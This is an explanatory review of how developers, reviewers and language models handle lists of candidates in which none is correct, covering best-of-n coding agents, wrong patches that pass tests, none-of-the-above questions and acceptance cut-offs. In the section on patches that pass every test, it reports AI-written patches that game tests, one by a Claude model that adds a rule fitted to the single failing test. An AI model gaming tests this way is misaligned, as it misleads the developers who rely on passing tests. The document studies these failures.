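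## Choosing among several AI-written code changes

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a program's files and run tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. A developer can use best-of-n by having the agent attempt the same task several times. Each attempt produces a patch, a proposed change to the code. Tests eliminate some of the patches, and the developer compares the rest and merges one into the main code.

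OpenAI's Codex agent began offering multiple versions of a code change in June 2025, according to Gülen (2025), in *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited users to "pick the best approach". A developer can request up to four attempts and inspect each one's changes separately, according to Vaughan (2026), in *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*. The code editor Cursor has a command that gives the same task to several models, each working in its own copy of the code. In Mux, a tool from the company Coder, a parent agent decides the final result instead of the developer. Coder's *Best of N* describes how this agent waits for all the attempts and then "synthesizes the strongest result".

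Rejecting every attempt is easy in Cursor, at least in principle. According to Cursor's *Worktrees*, nothing reaches the main code until the developer applies it, so a developer who likes none of the attempts can delete or ignore the copies. But the instructions go straight from comparing the attempts to picking one, with no way to record that they all failed and no advice on what to do next. A script for Codex in Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) tests the attempts and, if they all fail, stops with the message "No passing attempt found". This protects the developer only if the tests catch every wrong patch.

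### Wrong patches that pass every test

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the available tests, and correct only if it makes the program behave as intended. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a Java math library. A function was supposed to calculate the variance of part of a list, but one loop went through the weights for the whole list. The correct patch fixes the loop. Two other patches, also generated automatically, pass every test but change an earlier check so that the function skips the calculation and returns zero, one whenever there are exactly five numbers and the other whenever there is an odd number of them.

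Liang and colleagues collected 8,654 patches that 13 older repair programs had generated for 85 bugs, about 100 per bug. For 50 of the bugs, none of the patches was correct, so coverage, the share of bugs with at least one correct patch, was only 41%.

Language models do better, but they make the same kind of mistake. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a patch by Claude that passed all the developers' tests by adding a narrow rule tailored to the one test that had been failing. The SWE-bench benchmark uses tests to check models' fixes for real problems from open-source projects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11% of the patches that passed were wrong. The researchers confirmed 22 wrong patches by hand in a sample, and 11 of those would have passed even if the benchmark had run all of the projects' own tests.

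More tests can help. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes a method that compares how programs behave when they run. On one set of patches, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong ones and kept all 29 correct ones. The method therefore distinguished wrong patches from correct ones rather than just rejecting more patches overall, but it still let 48 wrong ones through. Developers can't always settle the matter by reading the code either. In another study in the review, 35 developers judged 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, and all five agreed on only 118 patches.

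### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Suppose a manager asks for a sales report that leaves out "inactive customers", meaning people who haven't ordered anything for a year, but the agent takes the phrase to mean people who have closed their accounts. Its four patches may look different but all leave out the wrong customers. If every inactive customer in the test data has also closed their account, all four patches pass. If the agent wrote the tests too, they probably contain the same misreading.

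The four attempts come from the same model and start from the same ambiguous request, so their agreement isn't the independent confirmation a developer could easily take it for. In the forum thread *Cursor 2.0.x*, one user asked why anyone would run the same model several times, since the results would presumably be very similar. The method in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (2024) nevertheless uses agreement among a model's programs as a sign of confidence when deciding whether to show the code to a developer.

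AI reviewers can make such mistakes consistently. In an experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a model reviewed short Python functions, each with one deliberate bug. It caught textbook bugs every time. But one function calculated a rate with the wrong interpolation method, which is hard to spot without knowing what the function is for. In all five reviews of that function, the model raised the same irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the code correct. When models from three families reviewed bugs of this harder kind, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. Asking several models, as Cursor's command does, is therefore probably better than asking one model repeatedly, although different models can still share a misreading.

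### If a quarter of the tasks are out of reach

Suppose a quarter of a team's tasks are beyond the model, perhaps because they depend on something nobody wrote down. On the other tasks, each attempt has a 60% chance of being right. A wrong patch passes the tests 30% of the time, a right one always does, and for now the attempts are independent. These are the results per 100 tasks:

| Attempts per task | At least one right patch | Nothing passes the tests | Only wrong patches pass |
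|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 38.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 73.1 | 6.5 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 1.4 | 23.6 |

Extra attempts eventually solve nearly every task the model is able to solve, but coverage can't rise above 75%. The number of tasks with only wrong patches to choose from rises from 16.5 to 23.6, because each new attempt at a task the model can't solve may produce a wrong patch that passes the tests. A team that measured how often the agent produced a patch that passed would see an improvement from about 62% to 99%.

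The example also suggests what to do after rejecting every option. If a single attempt is wrong, there is still a 55% chance that the model can do the task, so trying again makes sense. After four wrong attempts, that chance is only 7%. Another four would probably fail too, and the developer would do better to clarify the request, switch models or write the patch by hand.

Suppose all four attempts at an impossible task make the same mistake, so either all four patches pass the tests or none do. Then 7.5 of the 25 impossible tasks produce a passing patch, compared with 19 when the attempts were independent, but in those 7.5 cases the developer sees four patches that agree. On the tasks within reach, all four attempts are right only 13% of the time, which adds about 10 more unanimous lists. If wrong patches on those tasks all differ, 56% of unanimous lists are right. With a single attempt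 per task, 73% of the patches that pass the tests are right, so agreement is a bad sign in this example. Real attempts won't share every mistake, but a developer who sees only the patches can't tell how many they share.

### Developers given one wrong patch

Most experiments on how developers handle wrong patches used older repair programs and showed one patch at a time. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues had 95 people, including students and professional engineers, work on five bugs. Some saw a patch that other developers had rated highly, some saw a poorly rated one, and some were told only which part of the code contained the bug. All the patches passed the tests. People who saw the poorly rated patch fixed the bug correctly 33% of the time, compared with 48% for those told only the location and 71% for those who saw the highly rated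 patch. Average times were similar, at 16.3, 17.3 and 14.7 minutes respectively.

In a later experiment in *Program Repair* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), 20 people each worked on eight bugs. Participants spent longer on a bug when they had a wrong patch, but the patch still easily misled them.

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, provide the clearest figures. They gave 40 students, with a median of six years' programming experience, four tasks each from a set of nine Java bugs. The students had about 30 minutes per bug. They knew that a suggested patch might not help and that passing the tests didn't prove a bug was fixed. These are the numbers of students with each result:

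| Suggestion | Correct patch | Wrong patch that passes the tests | Patch that fails the tests | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, computer-generated | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a wrong suggestion, 27 of 40 students (67.5%) submitted a wrong patch that passed the tests, compared with 6 of 40 without one. The number of correct patches fell by only 7, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, while the number of students who submitted nothing fell by 12. The main effect of a wrong suggestion was that students submitted a wrong fix when they would otherwise have submitted nothing. For a software team, that may be worse than losing a few correct patches, because an unfixed bug stays on the to-do list.

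Wrong suggestions didn't save significant time either. Students took an average of 23.5 minutes with a wrong suggestion, 24.9 with no suggestion, and 19.6 with a correct computer-generated patch.

The table also implies that students will produce more correct patches with suggestions than without them if more than about 22% of the suggestions are correct. But they will submit fewer wrong patches only if more than about 68% are correct. Between those thresholds, suggestions increase both the number of bugs fixed and the number of wrong fixes submitted. If SWE-bench's 11% error rate applied to everyday work, suggestions that passed the tests would be well above both thresholds, although errors would be much more common on hard tasks.

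### Noticing a flaw and accepting the patch anyway

Eladawy and colleagues found that students often sensed a problem with wrong suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated wrong suggestions 6.05 on average and correct ones 8.75. Some wrote that a patch seemed to treat the symptom rather than the cause. More experienced programmers were no better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. In 30 of the 40 cases with a wrong suggestion, the student's explanation showed no real understanding of the bug, and in 23 of those the student used the suggestion anyway.

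AI reviewers also accept patches whose flaws they have noticed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku model, set to high effort, accepted 28 wrong patches and had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

The same study suggests that rejecting every patch with a known defect would be too strict. AI reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, and in 18 of those cases they had found a real defect that was also in the project's official fix. Reviewers need to know whether a patch has defects and which of them matter for the task.

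Many AI-written patches may get no close human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests, which are requests to merge a code change. About 71% of those written by agents had a recorded review, but only 42% of the reviewed ones had any comments from a person. People therefore left review comments on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, though they may have read others without commenting. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task.

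### Developers given a list

In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) tested lists that included the right option. They asked 12 MIT doctoral students to fix two bugs in C programs, with 20 to 40 minutes for each. Half the students were told only which line was faulty. The other half also saw five patches that changed that line and passed the tests. One of the five was correct, but the students weren't told that the list included a correct patch.

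The patches didn't lead to more correct fixes or save time. The six students who saw them submitted 12 patches. Seven came unchanged from the list, one was a modified version of a listed patch, and the students wrote the other four themselves. Cambronero and colleagues say the students "overwhelmingly picked the wrong patch" but don't give an exact number.

On average, the students spent about 3% of their time on patches that made a large change, such as disabling a whole block of code. For one of the bugs, such a patch was correct, but the wrong patches looked more reasonable because they changed less.

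Liang and colleagues came closer to testing all-wrong lists. They gave 30 computer science students four bugs, with up to 30 minutes for each. Depending on the bug, students worked without patches, with a plain list, or with a list and a program that asked questions to narrow it down. Two of the lists contained no correct patch, and the students didn't know which. These are the numbers who fixed each bug, out of ten:

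| List for this bug | No patches | Plain list | List with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 patches, 3 correct | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 48 patches, 1 correct | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 patches, all wrong | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 patches, all wrong | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two all-wrong lists had opposite effects. The eight wrong patches included pieces of the correct solution, and more students fixed the bug with them than without. The 24 wrong patches consisted of meaningless code, and half the students who saw them failed to fix a bug that everyone had fixed without help. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only ten students per cell and a different group in each column for any given bug. But the results show that a wrong patch, unlike a wrong face in a police lineup, can help by pointing a developer to the right part of the code.

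The questions are a promising way to help people reject a list. The program might ask whether a particular line should run during the test, or whether a function needs changing. Each answer eliminates the patches that conflict with it. If every patch is wrong, the list can shrink to nothing without the developer having to decide that they are all wrong. In a simulation with only correct answers, this happened for 29 of the 50 bugs that had no correct patch, after an average of about three questions. Real developers make mistakes, and some students accidentally eliminated correct patches. Even so, across all four bugs, students using the questions took 28% less time than those with plain lists and 25% less than those without patches.

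No published experiment appears to have compared a list of wrong patches with a single wrong patch for the same bug. Eladawy and colleagues used single patches, and Liang and colleagues compared having a list of patches with having none. Liang and colleagues also counted only successful fixes, so their results don't show how often students submitted a wrong patch from the list. A longer list might make it more likely that one wrong patch looks convincing, but developers might also notice differences between the patches and realize that something is wrong. They may get no such warning if the patches share a mistake.

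All these experiments also used people who were unfamiliar with the code and had little at stake. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its experiment and suggests that developers may check more carefully when mistakes have real consequences.

### Business users shown alternatives

People who can't program also use AI-written code, especially to analyze data. They usually see a description of what the code did, not the code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether marketing and sales professionals could find flaws in such analyses. In the first survey, ten people each reviewed eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. The researchers warned them each time that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who performed best. Even so, the participants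 didn't consistently find any of the flaws, and every participant missed some that could lead to bad business decisions.

In a second survey, with 18 people, all the analyses now appeared as a series of clear steps, and half also listed two alternatives for each step. For example, if the AI had chosen one statistical model, the participant would see two others with their advantages and drawbacks.

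On four of the eight tasks, people found the most flaws when they saw the alternatives, but on three others they found fewer than with the clear steps alone. One of those three was about how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when they saw the steps alone, compared with four of nine who also saw the alternatives and five of ten in the first survey. The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from a simple mistake.

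Where alternatives did help, most of the flaws people found were unrelated to those alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may prompt people to think more critically in general, though they call this early evidence. Participants listed flaws rather than accepting or rejecting each analysis, so the survey doesn't measure how many wrong analyses they would have used.

Several participants wanted charts and concrete figures instead of descriptions of methods. A chart might have helped with the price task, because a plot of sales against price would have shown only one point. The 22 professional analysts studied in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) started by checking what the AI had done. They often waited until something seemed wrong before looking at the data to see whether the results made sense.

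## Language models given multiple-choice questions with no right answer

Language models now do much of the choosing themselves, such as grading other models' answers, routing messages to the right department and deciding which software tool an agent should use next. Some companies sell "decision models" that only take a question and a list of options and give each option a probability. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three of these: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. Their probabilities add up to 1 even when every option is wrong.

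Most tests of how models handle lists with no correct option use exam questions, because researchers can make such a list just by removing the right answer.

### Three ways to take out the right answer

The answer to "What is 59 + 63?" is 122. A researcher can turn this question into an all-wrong list in three ways:

| Design | What the model sees | How it can reject the list |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 117 or 123, with an order to reply only "A" or "B" | Break the order and object |
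| Print a rejection option | 117, 123 or "none of the above" | Pick "none of the above" |
| Permit rejection | 117 or 123, with a note that it may answer "none" | Write "none" |

A model can be right in the first design only by disobeying its instructions, while the second design includes rejecting the list among the allowed choices. Some of the researchers did not check how often models also reject lists that contain the right answer.

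### The least incorrect option

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options and replaced the right answer with "none of the above". On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23%.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models about each option separately. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers but also 58% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that a model may pick the option it finds least incorrect without considering the others wrong.

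This sounds like relative judgment in witnesses, and as with witnesses, a lenient absolute standard could also explain it. If Llama independently accepted each of three wrong options 58% of the time, it would reject all three only about 7% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure would be 39%. Both models rejected all three more often than that when they saw the options together, so leniency alone could account for their failures.

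Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and told the models to think step by step. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. When it replaced a wrong answer instead, accuracy was 67.4%, so the presence of the phrase explains only a small part of the drop.

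Tam and colleagues describe the loss as a consistent 30–50%, but some models lost less and others more. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 91% to 66%, and Claude 3 Haiku from 80% to 21%.

Some of the loss probably comes from questions that still have a reasonable answer after the correct option is removed. One asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" looks like a reasonable choice. The researchers tried to exclude such questions and had GPT-4o do most of the sorting, but it agreed with human judgment on only 72% of a sample. The loss was also much smaller in college mathematics (18%) than in business ethics (66%). A model can work out the answer to a mathematics question and check whether it is listed, but in ethics it often has to compare the options, and the second-best one may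 be defensible.

### What happens to students

Students also do worse when "none of the above" is right. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, cited by Tam and colleagues, average scores fell from 61% to 42%. The students and models answered different questions, so the sizes of their losses aren't comparable. According to a summary in *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025), the option can make students less confident, and some then avoid it even when it is correct.

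Exam researchers also worry about the opposite problem, that students can get credit for "none of the above" without knowing the answer. A student may know that the capital of Australia isn't Paris, Rome or Madrid without having heard of Canberra. Even so, the option doesn't seem to make exams less reliable. Rich and Johanson found a reliability of 0.865 for questions with it and 0.828 for questions without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But Blendermann and colleagues found that the option could impair what students learned from a test, even when they received feedback, because they had spent time considering wrong answers.

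### Ordered to answer A or B

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) mainly used the first design, in which nothing tells the model that it can reject the list. Their questions included simple addition problems, 400 MMLU questions and 200 medical questions. Most had two wrong options and an instruction to respond "solely with A or B". One version added a warning that the answer might not be among the options, and another added an instruction to choose exactly one.

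The models were tested in August 2024. When one of the two options was right, GPT-4o answered every addition question correctly. When both were wrong, it never objected without a warning that this might happen, and objected less than 1% of the time with one. The warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rejections from almost none to 99%. The models were no more careful with medical questions, where a wrong answer could do harm.

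The most striking result concerns training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training adds instruction training and then preference training. Four models allowed a comparison on the additions. These are the rejection rates without a warning:

| Model | Base | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | not tested | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | not tested | 0% |
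| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | not tested | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |

All three Qwen models rejected questions with no right answer less often after post-training. In DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction training nearly eliminated these rejections, but preference training then raised the rejection rate to 100%, so preference training doesn't have to make models worse at recognizing that no option is correct.

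The scoring may overstate how well the base models reject wrong options. Góral and colleagues counted a response as a rejection if it gave the right answer, even if it never said that the options were wrong. A base model that ignored the instruction to give a letter and wrote "122" would therefore be counted as rejecting the options. In one published example, the base version of Qwen2-Math correctly noted that 122 wasn't listed, then invented and answered several more questions. Part of its high score may come from failing to follow instructions.

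The second design removes this advantage, because a model can reject the other options by choosing "none of the above". Elhady and colleagues replaced a random option with this choice across several benchmarks. For the eight models they tested both with and without post-training, scores fell by an average of 12.6 percentage points without it and 13.0 with it. "None of the above" was right on only a minority of these questions, so the loss on those alone must have been considerably larger in both cases.

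### People given the same trick questions

Góral and colleagues also gave a quiz of 30 addition questions to 50 people recruited through social media. The participants were not professional annotators, although the researchers were interested in what the results might mean for annotation. Three of the questions had no right option. Participants typed their answers into a text box, so they could object or write the correct sum.

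People averaged 26.5 correct answers on the other 27 questions. Fourteen of the 50 caught none of the three trick questions, and another 15 missed exactly one, so at least 29 wrongly selected an option. The paper reports that over 80% struggled, which probably includes everyone without a perfect score on the whole quiz. It also reports an average of 2.02 trick questions caught, slightly more than is possible given its counts. On average, the models did worse than people on the same questions.

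The researchers suggest that annotators who choose between two bad answers could pass the habit on to models through preference training. To look for evidence, they checked 50 mathematical comparisons from a public Anthropic data set for preference training and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. But these included at least one comparison in which the other answer was correct, where the annotator preferred 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9. Nobody compared models trained with and without such errors, so the link to models' behavior is still a hypothesis.

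### Newer models

Models released since then do much better, at least in mathematics and when the instructions mention that all the options may be wrong. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took ten-option mathematics questions, removed the right answer and told models: "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." They excluded questions on which another option was arguably right, such as one where 1:04 and 15:60 could express the same ratio. On questions that each model had solved in all three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash still picked a wrong option 9% of the time, GPT-5 10% and Claude Sonnet 5 19%.

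These models ran at low or medium reasoning effort, and more thinking might have helped. The study also didn't let models abstain when the right answer was present, so it couldn't measure how many right answers they would have missed because of the instruction.

GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had reliably solved in a mixed-subject set, compared with 13% in a mathematics set. The sets also differed in other ways, but the gap fits the subject differences that Tam and colleagues found.

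*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 hard questions from Arctic research. Every list had four answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". In the all-wrong version, another wrong answer replaced the right one. The first column below is calculated from the models' overall accuracy, so it is approximate.

| Model | Right answer listed: right choice | Right answer listed: abstained | All-wrong list: abstained |
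|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2% |

Astra rejected nearly three-quarters of the all-wrong lists, but mostly because it tended to abstain even when a right answer was listed. Fable 5.1 chose the right answer on 45 of every hundred questions when it was available. When the right answer was removed, Fable 5.1's abstentions rose by only 11 per hundred, while its wrong choices rose by 34. Wells's lineup experiment found a similar shift from the culprit to other lineup members when the culprit was removed, and rejections there also rose by 11 points.

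Only Astra and Fable 5.1 had a statistically significant increase in abstentions. Language models wrote the questions and wrong answers, and no Arctic expert checked them, so some lists may have had more or fewer right answers than intended. "I abstain" can also mean "I don't know", a reasonable response to a hard question even when the right answer is listed.

### Instructions and wording

One explanation for these failures is that models obey instructions to choose. In one of Góral and colleagues' tests, removing the instruction to respond with only A or B raised rejections from 9% to 84%. But that instruction also left the model no room to work out the sum, and letting models reason step by step produced a large improvement too.

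Simple obedience doesn't explain some other results. Llama 3.1 405B rejected the options in 43% of addition problems with no correct answer when the prompt contained no further instruction, and in 92% when the prompt added that the model must choose exactly one option. Perhaps the extra sentence made the model check the options more carefully. The exact wording did matter, since Llama's rejection rate averaged 80% across six rephrasings of the order to answer A or B.

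Models also fail when rejecting the list would be obedient. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested three ways to let models reject a list, using the same questions about long passages. Some lists had a printed "none" option. Others had no such option, but the instructions told the model to write "none" if the right answer was missing. The third version combined the options for five questions into one long list, again with permission to write "none". All models answered without extended reasoning. These are the rates of false selection on questions whose right answer was missing:

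| Model | Printed "none" option | Instruction only | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 30% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 57% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 78% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 98% | 100% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash responded similarly whether "none" was a printed option or an answer it was allowed to write in. Qwen3-8B almost never wrote "none" when explicitly permitted to, but chose it about half the time when it was printed as an option. A strong habit of answering with one of the letters would explain this better than obedience does.

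Compared with the combined list, printing the option also led ten of the eleven models to reject more questions that included the right answer. Qwen3-8B went from rejecting none of these to rejecting 19%. The increase looks at least partly like a change of criterion, as with the stronger warnings to eyewitnesses.

The same results count against the idea that models are merely unfamiliar with the phrase "none of the above", because printing the phrase helped. Tam and colleagues also tried four wordings on three models. "Answer not found" did worst for all three models, and the standard phrase was the best or close to it. No wording got any model above 50%.

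What the instructions say about rejection matters more. Kim and Jung compared three versions, all of which gave 4 points for a right answer, took away 1 for a wrong one and gave 0 for abstaining. These are the false selection rates on questions the models had reliably solved:

| Model | Told only the scoring | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
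| GPT-5 mini | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 48% | 28% |

Telling a model to abstain if unsure hardly helped, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. A model may have high confidence in which option is best without checking whether any of them is correct.

Larger penalties made almost no difference. With a penalty of half a point, a guess is worth making if it has more than an 11% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 2 points, the chance has to be above 33%. A model weighing doubtful guesses should therefore abstain more as the penalty rises, but GPT-5 mini made false selections about 13% of the time at every penalty Kim and Jung tried.

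### Weak knowledge

A model can't be expected to notice that the right answer is missing if it doesn't know that answer. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues, like Kim and Jung, looked only at questions the models reliably got right. This made little difference in mathematics, where GPT-5 made false selections on 11.6% of all questions and 10.2% of those it had reliably solved.

A model can, however, get a question right without knowing the answer, by eliminating the other options. This method fails when the right option is gone. Eltahir and colleagues measured how much models depend on elimination by combining the options for several questions, including all the right answers, so that each question had many more plausible wrong answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70% to 47%. Weak knowledge is therefore still a good explanation for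 how the smaller models behave when no option is right, even on questions they usually answer correctly.

In one test by Góral and colleagues, the answer options for addition problems were random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, although they could almost always add the numbers correctly. Llama 3.1 405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math rejected every list.

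### Close and unrelated wrong options

In Góral and colleagues' tests, when the wrong options for addition problems were numbers, the models chose the one closer to the right answer only about 53% of the time. If the models had been selecting the least incorrect option, this figure should have been much higher.

Closeness matters a great deal when rejecting the list is easy. Munot gave the three decision models lists with no right option and a printed "none of the above". Some lists held random options from other questions. Others kept the original wrong options, which were about related matters. These are the shares of lists on which the models correctly chose "none of the above":

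| Wrong options on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Related passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of human rights law | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The two rows of passages are the cleanest comparison because both use the same kind of question. The model had to find passages that supported the answer to a factual question, but the supporting passages were missing. Related passages lowered the rate of correct rejections by 12 to 21 percentage points.

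The results for the legal lists are much worse, but closeness is probably not the only reason. The models read the facts of a human rights case and chose which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state had violated. In the 153 cases used for these lists, the state had violated none of the ten. To reject a list, a model had to decide the whole case correctly, not just notice that the options were irrelevant. In the full set of 1,000 cases, 85% involved a violation, so a model that leaned toward finding one would usually have been right.

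Without a "none of the above" option, Jev and Liquid d1 had to choose from the listed options, and they answered every list. GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refused to answer and gave no reason. It refused 46% of the lists of random options, with and without "none of the above" combined, but far fewer of the other lists. When Munot sent one refused list again with "none of the above" added, the model answered it.

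Developers could not have identified the all-wrong legal lists by looking for low probabilities. On the legal lists without a "none of the above" option, the models gave their top choice an average probability of between 83% and 87%. When a legal list had exactly one right option, the models' probabilities were accurate to within about 3 points on average, so a top choice at 85% was right roughly 85% of the time. A top choice could also get 85% on an all-wrong list, where it was never right, so the probability could not be used to distinguish the two kinds of list.

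## Training and thresholds that let a model reject every candidate

A system can also check its own shortlist before anyone sees it, and hold the list back or add a warning if nothing on it is good enough. Plain best-of-n can't do this because it must return one of its candidates, as must the other selection methods that *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes. The simplest change is to add a cut-off that the top candidate's score must meet.

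### Longer lists need a higher cut-off

In the signal detection model, a single wrong candidate passes a cut-off of 1.5 with probability 0.067. With 100 independent wrong candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.933^100, or more than 99.9%, so the system would almost never reject the whole list.

To hold false selections to about 7%, each wrong candidate can have only about a 0.0007 chance of passing, which moves the cut-off to about 3.2. These are the figures for several list lengths, with a d′ of 2:

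| Wrong candidates | False selections at a cut-off of 1.5 | Cut-off that holds them to about 7% | Chance that one right candidate passes the higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 6 | 34% | 2.27 | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 3.2 | 12% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.8 | 4% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 4.35 | 1% |

The cut-off has to keep rising, though slowly, as the number of candidates grows. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that test changes to themselves on a benchmark and keep any that do well enough. Even if every change is worthless, one will almost certainly pass eventually unless the cut-off rises fast enough as more are tried. In standard deviations, it has to grow roughly like the square root of 2 ln(n), where n is the number of changes tried, which gives 3.0 for 100 changes and 4.3 for 10,000.

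The last column of the table assumes that only one candidate is right. If ten of 100 candidates are right, at least one passes a cut-off of 3.2 about 71% of the time. A strict cut-off is therefore most likely to reject every right candidate on tasks that the model only occasionally gets right, and these are hard to tell apart from tasks it can't do at all.

### A rising cut-off in practice

Rho and Lee set the cut-off from observed scores instead of a bell curve, using the zero point of their reward model. They generated 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and kept the prompts on which the model rarely produced an acceptable answer. They then pooled the scores from these hard prompts. If F(s) is the share of pooled scores at or below s, the cut-off for n answers is the score at which

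F(cut-off)^n = F(0)

The cut-off was set so that all n answers score below it as often as a single answer scores below zero. It was 0.26 for four answers and 0.75 for 32.

Their system writes 16 answers and stops if the best one passes. Otherwise it writes 16 more and applies the stricter cut-off for 32. If nothing passes, it can return the best answer anyway, return nothing or hand the request to a person. These are the counts from their test, which used simulated raters:

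| | Best of 32, cut-off at zero | Two batches of 16, rising cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answer accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable answer rejected | 177 | 336 |
| Acceptable answer accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable answer rejected | 74 | 548 |

With one answer per prompt, the system accepted 104 unacceptable answers. Sampling 32 answers per prompt with a fixed cut-off doubled that number. The rising cut-off reduced it to 63, which Rho and Lee present as a 70% reduction in failures relative to the fixed cut-off. But the rising cut-off also rejected 474 more acceptable answers, about three for every unacceptable one it stopped. That is worthwhile only if showing a bad answer does more than about three times as much harm as withholding a good one.

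A developer can also pick a cut-off from past cases with known answers. The procedure in *I-CALM* (2026) tests possible cut-offs and counts the wrong answers that each one accepts. It keeps a cut-off only if an upper confidence limit on the error rate is below the target. With three errors in 100 accepted answers, the observed rate is 3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 7.6%, so those cases couldn't support a guarantee that the error rate is below 5%. The guarantee would also fail if coverage dropped.

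### Candidates and judges that share mistakes

The table of cut-offs assumes that candidates are independent. If their strengths have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong candidates passes a cut-off of 1.5 is about 64%, and a cut-off of about 2.9 limits false selections to 7%. Correlation lowers the average risk but concentrates the errors in some tasks, where the scoring model overrates a mistake that many candidates share and they all pass.

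Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used nearly 25,000 mathematics prompts. A small language model wrote eight answers to each, and automatic checkers marked them. The checkers' errors on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, although Xin notes that some of this correlation may reflect how hard each prompt was. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the standard formula for how many independent observations n correlated ones are worth, which is n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). By that formula, Xin's eight answers to a prompt are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

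That number is unsuitable for setting a cut-off because the formula describes averages, while a cut-off has to rule out the strongest wrong candidate. By the formula, 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.5 count as only two, which would suggest a cut-off of about 1.8. With that cut-off, nearly half of the lists with no correct candidate would still produce a false selection.

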